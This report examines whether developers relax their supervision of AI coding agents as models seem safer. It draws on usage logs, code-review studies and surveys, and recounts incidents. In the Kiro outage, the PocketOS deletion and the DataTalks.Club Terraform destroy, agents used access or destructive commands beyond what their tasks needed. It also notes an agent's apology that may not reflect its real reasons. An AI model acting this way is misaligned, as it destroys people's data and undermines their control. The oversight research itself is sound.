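| Standard model | Baseline | Shows the effect of belief alone |
| Truly more cautious model | Shows the effect of experience alone | Resembles a real launch of a safer model |

The descriptions can be true. The AAA Foundation changed the emphasis without leaving out important safety information, and most providers could truthfully call even their standard model more cautious than an earlier one. The two models should be equally fast and capable, or people might grant more access because one is more useful. Researchers should also choose the visible mistakes carefully. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off an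 AI more than errors on hard ones, so a model that made fewer mistakes, but on easier tasks, might not seem safer.

One main outcome would be the permissions people grant, such as access to folders, networks and passwords, and whether they switch to auto-approve. Researchers should record these on the first day, before anyone has much experience with the model, and again at the end. A questionnaire about trust wouldn't be enough, since labels can change opinions without changing behaviour.

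The other measure would be how many planted unauthorised actions get stopped. Each developer would face the same three at random times, so that people with the safer model would have just as many to catch. An action would count as caught if either the person or their settings stopped it. The experiment would also include a few unusual but harmless actions, to test whether people were checking carefully or just refusing more. With only three unauthorised actions planted in two weeks, the cautious model should still seem cautious.

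If people compensate for risk, those who read that the standard model is "more cautious" should grant it more access from the first day. If they become complacent, they should gradually catch less of the model's overreach while keeping their settings the same. If they recalibrate sensibly, those with the standard model should tighten their settings again after seeing it make mistakes, whatever its description said. If they loosen their controls mainly for convenience, all four groups should do so at about the same rate. Testing crowding out would require a fifth group, with the standard model and a new safeguard from the provider.

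The researchers could also calculate the offset. Suppose the standard model causes $600 of damage per 1,000 tasks in the baseline group. Replaying the cautious model's actions under that group's settings and refusal rates gives an estimate of $120, a reduction of $480. If the cautious model causes $300 of damage when its users know it is more cautious, their behavior has cancelled $180 of that reduction, an offset of 37.5%.

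The experiment would need about 330 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in the share who switch to auto-approve. That makes roughly 1,300 for the four main groups, which is not many more than Anthropic hired, but each would have to take part for two weeks. If the developers catch as little overreach as Anthropic's testers did, a fall in the amount they catch would be harder to detect, because there would be little room for it to fall.

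Even this experiment would test individual developers, not companies where an administrator sets the permissions. To study companies, a provider could give a new, more cautious model to a randomly chosen group of them first and record whether their administrators then loosen the settings.

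## Usage records from coding agents and code review

Usage records show how people supervise agents on their own projects, where mistakes can have consequences for them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. Nobody randomly assigned these users to safer or less safe models, so the records are stronger evidence of how supervision changed than of why it changed.

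### Auto-approval and interruptions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds up with use. Claude Code's default settings could also explain part of the rise. They required approval for each action, so some people may have wanted auto-approve from the start, for reasons that had little to do with the model's safety, and taken a while to switch it on.

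The heaviest users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to drop the prompts on their first day than most users ever become, so the curve probably overstates how much a typical person changes.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

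People mostly interrupt Claude for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but an interruption usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes files in under a second. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

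Agents that customers build themselves show a similar pattern. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People may supervise complex tasks less because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, not because they trust the model more. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

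*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected independent records from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although Anthropic released several new models in that time. It also stayed stable while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

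An automated scanner found 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote entirely. Weaker checking could explain the difference, but developers may also use agents to write different kinds of software. A third of the flaws came from a single bad practice in how projects refer to outside build scripts. The number of projects in the sample also more than tripled between April and September, and about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

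### Longer turns across model releases

In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, even though Opus 4.5 came out partway through that period.

If people gave an agent more freedom as soon as a better model arrived, the line should have jumped at each release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic argues from this that better capabilities can't be the only cause. The same argument applies to safety, because a new model is usually both more capable and safer. The smooth rise therefore counts against the simplest version of risk compensation, in which deployers relax their safeguards as soon as they read that a new model is more cautious.

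Anthropic's graph could still fit a gradual loosening of supervision. Most people learn how safe a model is by using it, and someone who sees fewer mistakes each week might supervise it a little less each week. Any sudden change would also look more gradual on the graph, because users don't all switch to a new model on the same day and the graph shows a seven-day average.

An opposing change could also hide a jump. Suppose a new model finishes the same work in 20% less time and its users respond by giving it tasks that are 25% larger. The average turn stays the same length (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), even though people changed their behaviour on the day of the release. Anthropic lists several such influences. Agents increasingly split work between copies of themselves, the product improves daily, and new users keep arriving. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated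 that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, so the work was changing too.

Turn length is a poor measure of permissions. An agent can work for an hour in a sandbox, unable to damage anything outside it, or delete a customer database in the first second of a short turn. The trend also describes only one turn in a thousand, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. A graph of how many people used auto-approve before and after each release would be much more informative, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

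The trend didn't last either. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when Claude Code's user base was doubling and people were returning from holidays to what may have been more tightly defined work. If the threshold had kept doubling every three months, it would have reached nearly five hours by September. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it fluctuated and was 55 minutes for the whole period from January. The two datasets cover different users, so they don't form a single series, but they give no reason to think that agents' longest turns kept growing at the earlier rate.

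The best sign that people reduce supervision when better performance warrants it comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task while using a password it wasn't authorized to use.

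Anthropic also argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It cites an estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn in Claude Code. If so, people still have some restraint to relax, which Trammell's critic doubted. But the estimate is for tasks that the model completes only half the time, and it measures competence, not caution, so someone who checks on the model more than once in five hours isn't obviously being too careful.

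### Approved prompts and lasting permissions

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August, it reported 97%. If the two figures measure the same thing, refusals fell by more than half, from 7% of prompts to 3%.

People may have been reviewing the agent's proposals less carefully, or the agent may have been proposing fewer actions worth refusing. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to grant permission when an action matched what they had asked for. A model that follows instructions more closely should therefore get more approvals, even from people who review carefully.

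A reviewer can also approve nearly everything and still be effective. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions but stopped most of the planted commands that human testers approved.

Users do look critically at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Baumann and colleagues' records are consistent with this. Presenting a finished plan makes up only 0.1% of the agent's actions, but 14.7% of its last actions in turns that users interrupted. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change course, whereas approval prompts come dozens of times a day and often contain a command that takes some effort to understand.

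This contrast suggests that repetition and inconvenience do more than trust in the model to make people stop checking. Someone who had stopped checking because the model seemed safe would presumably accept more of its plans too. The comparison is imperfect because people often reject a plan when they want a different design, and they can trust an agent not to delete anything without trusting its design choices.

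Many users have stopped some or all of the prompts from appearing:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. (Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and can do almost anything the user can.)
- Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% have a rule nearly as broad, such as one that exempts Python. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule.
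- 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The 62% figure includes both people who once exempted a harmless command and people who never see a prompt. The 25% figure is more worrying, but some of those sessions may have had other protection. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends bypassing the checks only in isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many people follow that advice, so it's unclear how many of these sessions belong to people who replaced one control with another, as the developer with the restricted account did.

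The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Rules stay in the settings file until someone removes them, so this share could keep rising even if people weren't becoming more permissive. Rules also carry over from one model to the next, so a deployer who loosened the settings for a cautious model could later switch to a less cautious one without tightening them.

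Anthropic says that many users write these broad rules for convenience, and that engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, were moving towards bypassing the checks because they were tired of prompts. If convenience were the only reason, people should stop bypassing checks once they have a less disruptive control. Gusto did adopt automated review because it was less disruptive. But Anthropic introduced automated review in March, and according to its August report, a quarter of sessions still used bypass mode. Some of those users may not have had access to automated review, and others may not have changed a setting that worked for them.

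### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the damage that agents did with and without a person approving their actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a production database. In auto mode, where the automated reviewer decides, the figure was 2.4%. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

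If these figures reflect a real difference, people who hand approval over to an automated reviewer are making themselves safer rather than relaxing their safeguards. Business customers who use auto mode also produce about 25% more proposed code changes, and the extra work may expose them to more risk. Even if all of it came from additional sessions, total harm would still fall by 52% instead of 62%, which would offset about 15% of the reduction.

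Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could mislead. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if sessions were flagged for actions that the reviewer blocked before they did any harm. The bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags sessions in each mode.

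Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen auto mode for safer work. Some manual-mode users had probably written broad rules that stopped most prompts, so the comparison may be a poor guide to people who read every prompt. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for such users. The comparison also leaves out sessions in which users bypassed all the checks, which would show more directly what people lose when they drop their safeguards.

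Anthropic published these results alongside prompt injection tests by an outside company, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also wrote that he now wants to work harder to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, because the latest models are so good at finding ways through firewalls. This is a single case of someone deciding to tighten his safeguards after reading about a safer system.

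### Reviews of agents' code on GitHub

Many teams also check an agent's code after the agent has finished. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests.

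The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later one. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Because the study compares people with their own earlier reviews, it avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's auto-approve curve.

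Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval depended more on how many reviews someone had done than on the date. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, describes approval of human-written code as showing no clear trend. The evidence that it fell is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't rise along with approval of agents' code.

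Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, because the people who became more approving also left fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. This isn't very convincing, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to change. Better code should therefore get more approvals and fewer comments, even from someone who reads every line. The follow-up also found that the comments people did write were about as long, specific and constructive as before.

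Review times don't show whether deployers relaxed their safeguards either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time pull requests spent in a queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading the code. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog, or may have decided that agents' code could wait.

People may also have become better at using agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection of pull requests and found that 26% of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on human-written code. With practice, reviewers may give clearer instructions and choose more suitable tasks, and so get better code from the same model. This would explain why approval rose with experience, and only for agents, without anyone becoming less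 careful.

Outside this group of frequent reviewers, the evidence for weaker scrutiny is mixed. Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing agents' requests about as often as human-written ones (30.1% and 30.8%). Some people may also have read and approved code without leaving a record. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

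It remains a serious possibility that reviewers' trust was warranted, because the agents received updates during 2025 and neither study by Yu and colleagues measured the quality of the agents' code. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, about 9 to 10 percentage points. The similarity could mean that the reviewers had changed, but all three agents could also have improved at the same time. Habituation probably accounts for some of the rise, since it appears in many other settings, but these data don't show how much.

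Records of bugs found after approval would help separate the two explanations. Suppose 10% of approved pull requests initially contained a serious bug, or about 3 in every 100 reviews. If approvals then rose from 30.1% to 36.8% because the code had improved, the share with a serious bug should stay at 10% or fall. If the additional approvals were all mistakes by inattentive reviewers, that share would rise to about 26%.

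## What developers say about supervising agents

Anthropic's logs show that experienced users auto-approve more, but not why. They may trust the model, be tired of prompts or have a deadline, and researchers have to ask them to find out. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

The researchers started with 583 submissions, 492 from social media posts and referrals and 91 from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate entries and failed attention checks, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then dropped 251 people from the social media group who had finished in under 13 minutes, since the survey should have taken 20 to 30. After checking 38 suspicious responses by hand, they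 excluded seven more, one of which contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Discarding almost two thirds of the submissions could have skewed the results, but the main findings were in the same direction in both groups, and the 13-minute cutoff removed nobody from Prolific. The respondents aren't a representative sample of developers, and 64% lived in the United States.

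### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it writes, so reviewing the code isn't enough. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was too small to rule out a real gap of up to about 19 percentage points.

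The 61% also sounds worse than it is, because someone who approves only internet access without looking counts the same as someone who approves everything. The share of all respondents who approved a given type of action without looking ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were also more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production systems.

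Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. They could have made up for this with other safeguards, as the developer with the restricted account did, but the survey found no link between autonomy and the use of any safeguard. However, the survey didn't cover lists of pre-approved commands or measure how tightly developers restricted their agents' access.

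Autonomy also depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. A company that lets employees choose their own settings will therefore probably end up with some very loose ones, whatever model it buys.

### Knowing about incidents

In the survey, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to often approve agents' actions without close review. This is the opposite of what would happen if people were careful in proportion to the risks they knew about. Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents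 made little difference. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

Heavier use probably explains part of this despite the adjustment. Among people who use agents daily, one may run a single agent and another six, and the person running six will see more go wrong and get tired of more prompts. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who approve actions without reading them may cause more of the incidents they know about. And people who know how to check a command properly may be more willing to admit that they don't do it.

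Experiencing a failure may also make people less worried about it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 frequent users of agents each rated five kinds of failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also 0.9 points more willing to keep delegating. This may be reasonable, since most failures are recoverable. However, people who had a severe failure may have stopped using agents, in which case the study would have missed them.

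This explanation works less well for people who have only read about incidents. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The survey result is still compatible with risk compensation, because a developer can know that agents in general cause accidents and still believe that their own is safe.

### Reasons for checking less

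The most detailed reasons for supervising agents less closely come from *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another, describing work due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". A third worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. These self-reports give some support to convenience, habituation and recalibration as explanations.

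Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Instead, many checked its plan beforehand and ran tests afterwards, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype, while another read every line of code that had to fit into a larger system.

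For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and then analysed discussions on Reddit. Some users said that a good plan let them leave agents running "for days without interruption". These users are mainly trusting their own instructions, which the agent may not follow. Departures from the plan or the expected course of work made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found in Reddit posts.

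Sometimes developers trust a model because they can't check it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said of unfamiliar software libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model". Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who can't judge a machine's decisions. It could lead developers to relax their checks without thinking the model is safe.

Some people tighten their controls after a bad experience. One of the 15 software engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) had taken away an agent's permission to write files because it kept making changes he didn't want. That is a sensible recalibration, but it may not be the usual response. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards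 rewriting their instructions or checking the work by hand.

### Trust in the provider

One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* mentioned the vendor's reputation and its safeguards around dangerous operations as reasons to grant permissions, which is the closest anyone comes to naming a safer model as a reason to relax supervision. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant one if they trusted the tool or vendor from experience or reputation.

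This is some evidence that trust loosens controls, but the question didn't separate trust based on experience from trust based on reputation. A developer who has watched a tool work well for a year would give the same answer as one who has only heard that its provider takes safety seriously. Limits on the agent also mattered to more people than trust did, with 82% more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment and 98% if the permission was read-only. Some permissions were ruled out entirely by many respondents, as 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% said they would never give it full administrator rights.

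Nobody in these studies appears to describe dropping a control because a new model was more cautious than the last one, though the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed contain a hint of this kind of response. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which agents didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share in which they wasted time or money, or stopped too early, rose. The researchers suggest that users may have started delegating larger tasks as models got better at following instructions, which would be a kind of compensation. But these are shares of all reported failures, so when one kind becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if nobody has changed how they use agents.

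### What would earn an agent more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups:

| What developers wanted | Examples | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | Gets the work right, remembers the project | 66% |
| Observable agents | Shows what it is doing, asks instead of guessing | 35% |
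| Bounded agents | Works within permissions and approval checkpoints | 34% |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes are easy to undo or contain | 19% |

In 59% of the answers, developers asked for agents that were observable, bounded or reversible, so good work alone isn't enough for many of them. One wanted it to be hard for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

The 59% overstates the demand for external safeguards, though, because a provider can train a model to ask instead of guessing. Only the bounded and reversible groups are clearly about controls outside the model, and together they make up between 34% and 54% of the answers, depending on their overlap. The reliable group is mostly about competence, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a more cautious model.

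These answers also imply that better external safeguards would lead some developers to grant more autonomy. In the road studies, people responded less to measures that only made crashes less harmful, partly because they rarely noticed those measures. Developers do notice an undo button, and a fifth of the answers mentioned something like it. If a provider adds one, some people will probably give their agents riskier work. The button could still be worth adding if it works on everything the agent can change, but it can't recall an email or a leaked password.

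Some people decide what an agent can access before it starts work. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine and can send messages, edit files and run commands. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), its users described risk in terms of what the agent could reach, and they set those limits when they installed it. One ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Others would accept fewer check-ins if they were well timed. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened.

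In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing the student a draft. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5 on this task, compared with 2.4 to 2.85 on the others. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

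The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning the user accepts that the work was good but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission. The email also got the lowest success score, 3.7 out of 5, while every other task scored at least 4.3, so some of the regret may have been about quality. But the students showed no similar demand for approval in a high-stakes task where the agent only recommended which file to submit. They seemed to care most about whether the agent would do something they couldn't undo.

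These students wanted different controls for different tasks, whereas developers gave their agents nearly the same autonomy for every activity. The two results are compatible because activities such as testing and documentation each include both harmless and dangerous actions. Setting permissions for each type of action would suit the students better than setting one level of autonomy for the whole agent.

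### How far to trust the answers

Developers don't always act on what they say is important. Bappy and colleagues interviewed engineers about security, then had 14 of them complete coding tasks with an AI agent. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems on their own. The code wasn't for real use, and one engineer said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work. But he had just spent part of an hour discussing security, which should have made him more careful than usual.

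Answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. Both figures could be too high, since few professionals like to admit that they approve security prompts without reading them.

People may also fail to recall an experience until someone describes it to them. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to recall a time when an agent had let them down, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology. After reading an example, 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it. No developers said they relaxed their safeguards because a model became safer, but the researchers didn't ask them about this directly, so their not mentioning it is only weak evidence that none did.

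Developers can report fairly reliably that prompts annoy them or that they want an undo button, but they are less likely to know why their own habits changed. Someone who sees fewer mistakes each month may stop checking and blame impatience. Someone who turned off the prompts to save time may cite the provider's reputation because it sounds more responsible. A coding tool could get better answers by asking users why they are switching to auto-approve when they do it, and recording which model they were using and how long they had used it. If more people answered "this model is safer" in the weeks after a release, and also granted wider access, that would be much better evidence of compensation than anything in these surveys.

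## Incidents in which an agent had more access than its task needed

Accident reports sometimes show which controls were in place when an agent did damage, and developers' survey answers can't show this. The useful questions about each incident are what the agent could do, which control could have stopped it, whether anyone had removed that control, and whether they removed it because they trusted the model.

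### The Cost Explorer outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. According to the newspaper's four sources, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees who spoke to the newspaper, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers hadn't asked a second person to approve the changes, as they normally would have.

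Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual action. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Techzine quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

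The company also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so that part of the dispute seems to be about which division the event belonged to.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, because both point to weak access control. A misconfigured role explains why someone could delete the environment, but a person with the same role might well have chosen a smaller repair. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

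It is harder to tell whether anyone had removed a control. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting, and Amazon doesn't say which. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", which suggests nobody was checking each step. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, so engineers must have been able to get that access without a review before. Those involved may have used a gap in the rules rather than broken a rule.

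None of the people quoted say the engineers skipped the second approval because they thought Kiro was safe. The engineers may have been in a hurry, or under pressure to use the tool. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking whether they did.

A similar argument followed a series of outages in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that internal Amazon documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. An Amazon engineer, who wasn't describing the December outage, told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". They may stop because of habituation,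 warranted trust or lack of time.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in a staging environment (a copy of the software for testing changes). As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes, the agent ran into a credential problem and found an API token, a digital key that lets software give instructions to a service, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database at Railway, the company's cloud host.

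The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours and restored what it could from a three-month-old backup. Crane confirmed the following Monday that the lost data had been recovered, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that PocketOS had created the token for routine work with Railway's command-line tool and didn't realise that it could also reach production. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make it obvious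 which to choose. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which a customer could undo them, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

Nobody seems to have removed these two controls. PocketOS had never had a narrow token, and Railway had never put a delay on that part of its API. An approval prompt in Cursor could also have stopped the command, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether anyone at PocketOS had turned prompts off.

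In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), Railway's spokesperson says that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, since the agent found the token while looking for a way around an error. But an agent can use any token it can read, so its permissions include those of every token in its files. A deployer who lists only the permissions they meant to give will underestimate what the agent can do.

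Crane did rely on the model to some extent. He expected vendors to tell him that he should have used a better one, so he wrote, "We were running the best model the industry sells", and added that he had configured it with explicit safety rules. Afterwards he called such rules "advisory, not enforcing". This is some evidence that he expected the model and the rules to prevent this sort of accident. But he didn't know the agent had production access, so it doesn't show that he gave it that access because he trusted it.

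The rule that the agent quoted afterwards also had a gap. It banned destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A sensible person would see that the rule's purpose covered both, but a deployer who relies on written rules is relying on the model to apply them that way. The agent also wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume because, as Live Science cautions, a model can produce apologetic text to suit the person asking. Many headlines nevertheless treated the statement as a confession.

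Anthropic had described almost the same behaviour a month earlier, in an example adapted from its internal incident log. An agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking. A deployer who read about that case could have guessed that a stray token was dangerous, even with a leading model.

### Two users who blamed their own overconfidence

The clearest case of someone giving up a safeguard is that of Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a provider of online data courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains how Claude Code destroyed the course platform in February 2026, along with 2.5 years of homework and projects.

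Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written plan and uses a "state file" that lists what already exists. He had left this file on his old computer, so when the agent ran Terraform, it began building duplicates of systems that were already running. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then gave it an archive from the old computer that contained the state file. The agent swapped that file in without his noticing, then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the old state file listed the live platform, so the command destroyed that too, including the automatic backups he could see. AWS found another copy and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

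Before this, Claude had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform. He rejected the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The advice was sound, but it couldn't protect him because he was free to ignore it.

Grigorev wrote that he had treated the Terraform commands as something he could delegate, and that this "removed the last safety layer". He said he had trusted the agent too much, though mainly to do the job correctly, and he doesn't mention its safety training or a new release. Chandler reports that none of Grigorev's precautions changed how he used the agent, but Grigorev wrote in his post that he now reviews every plan himself and no longer lets agents run the commands.

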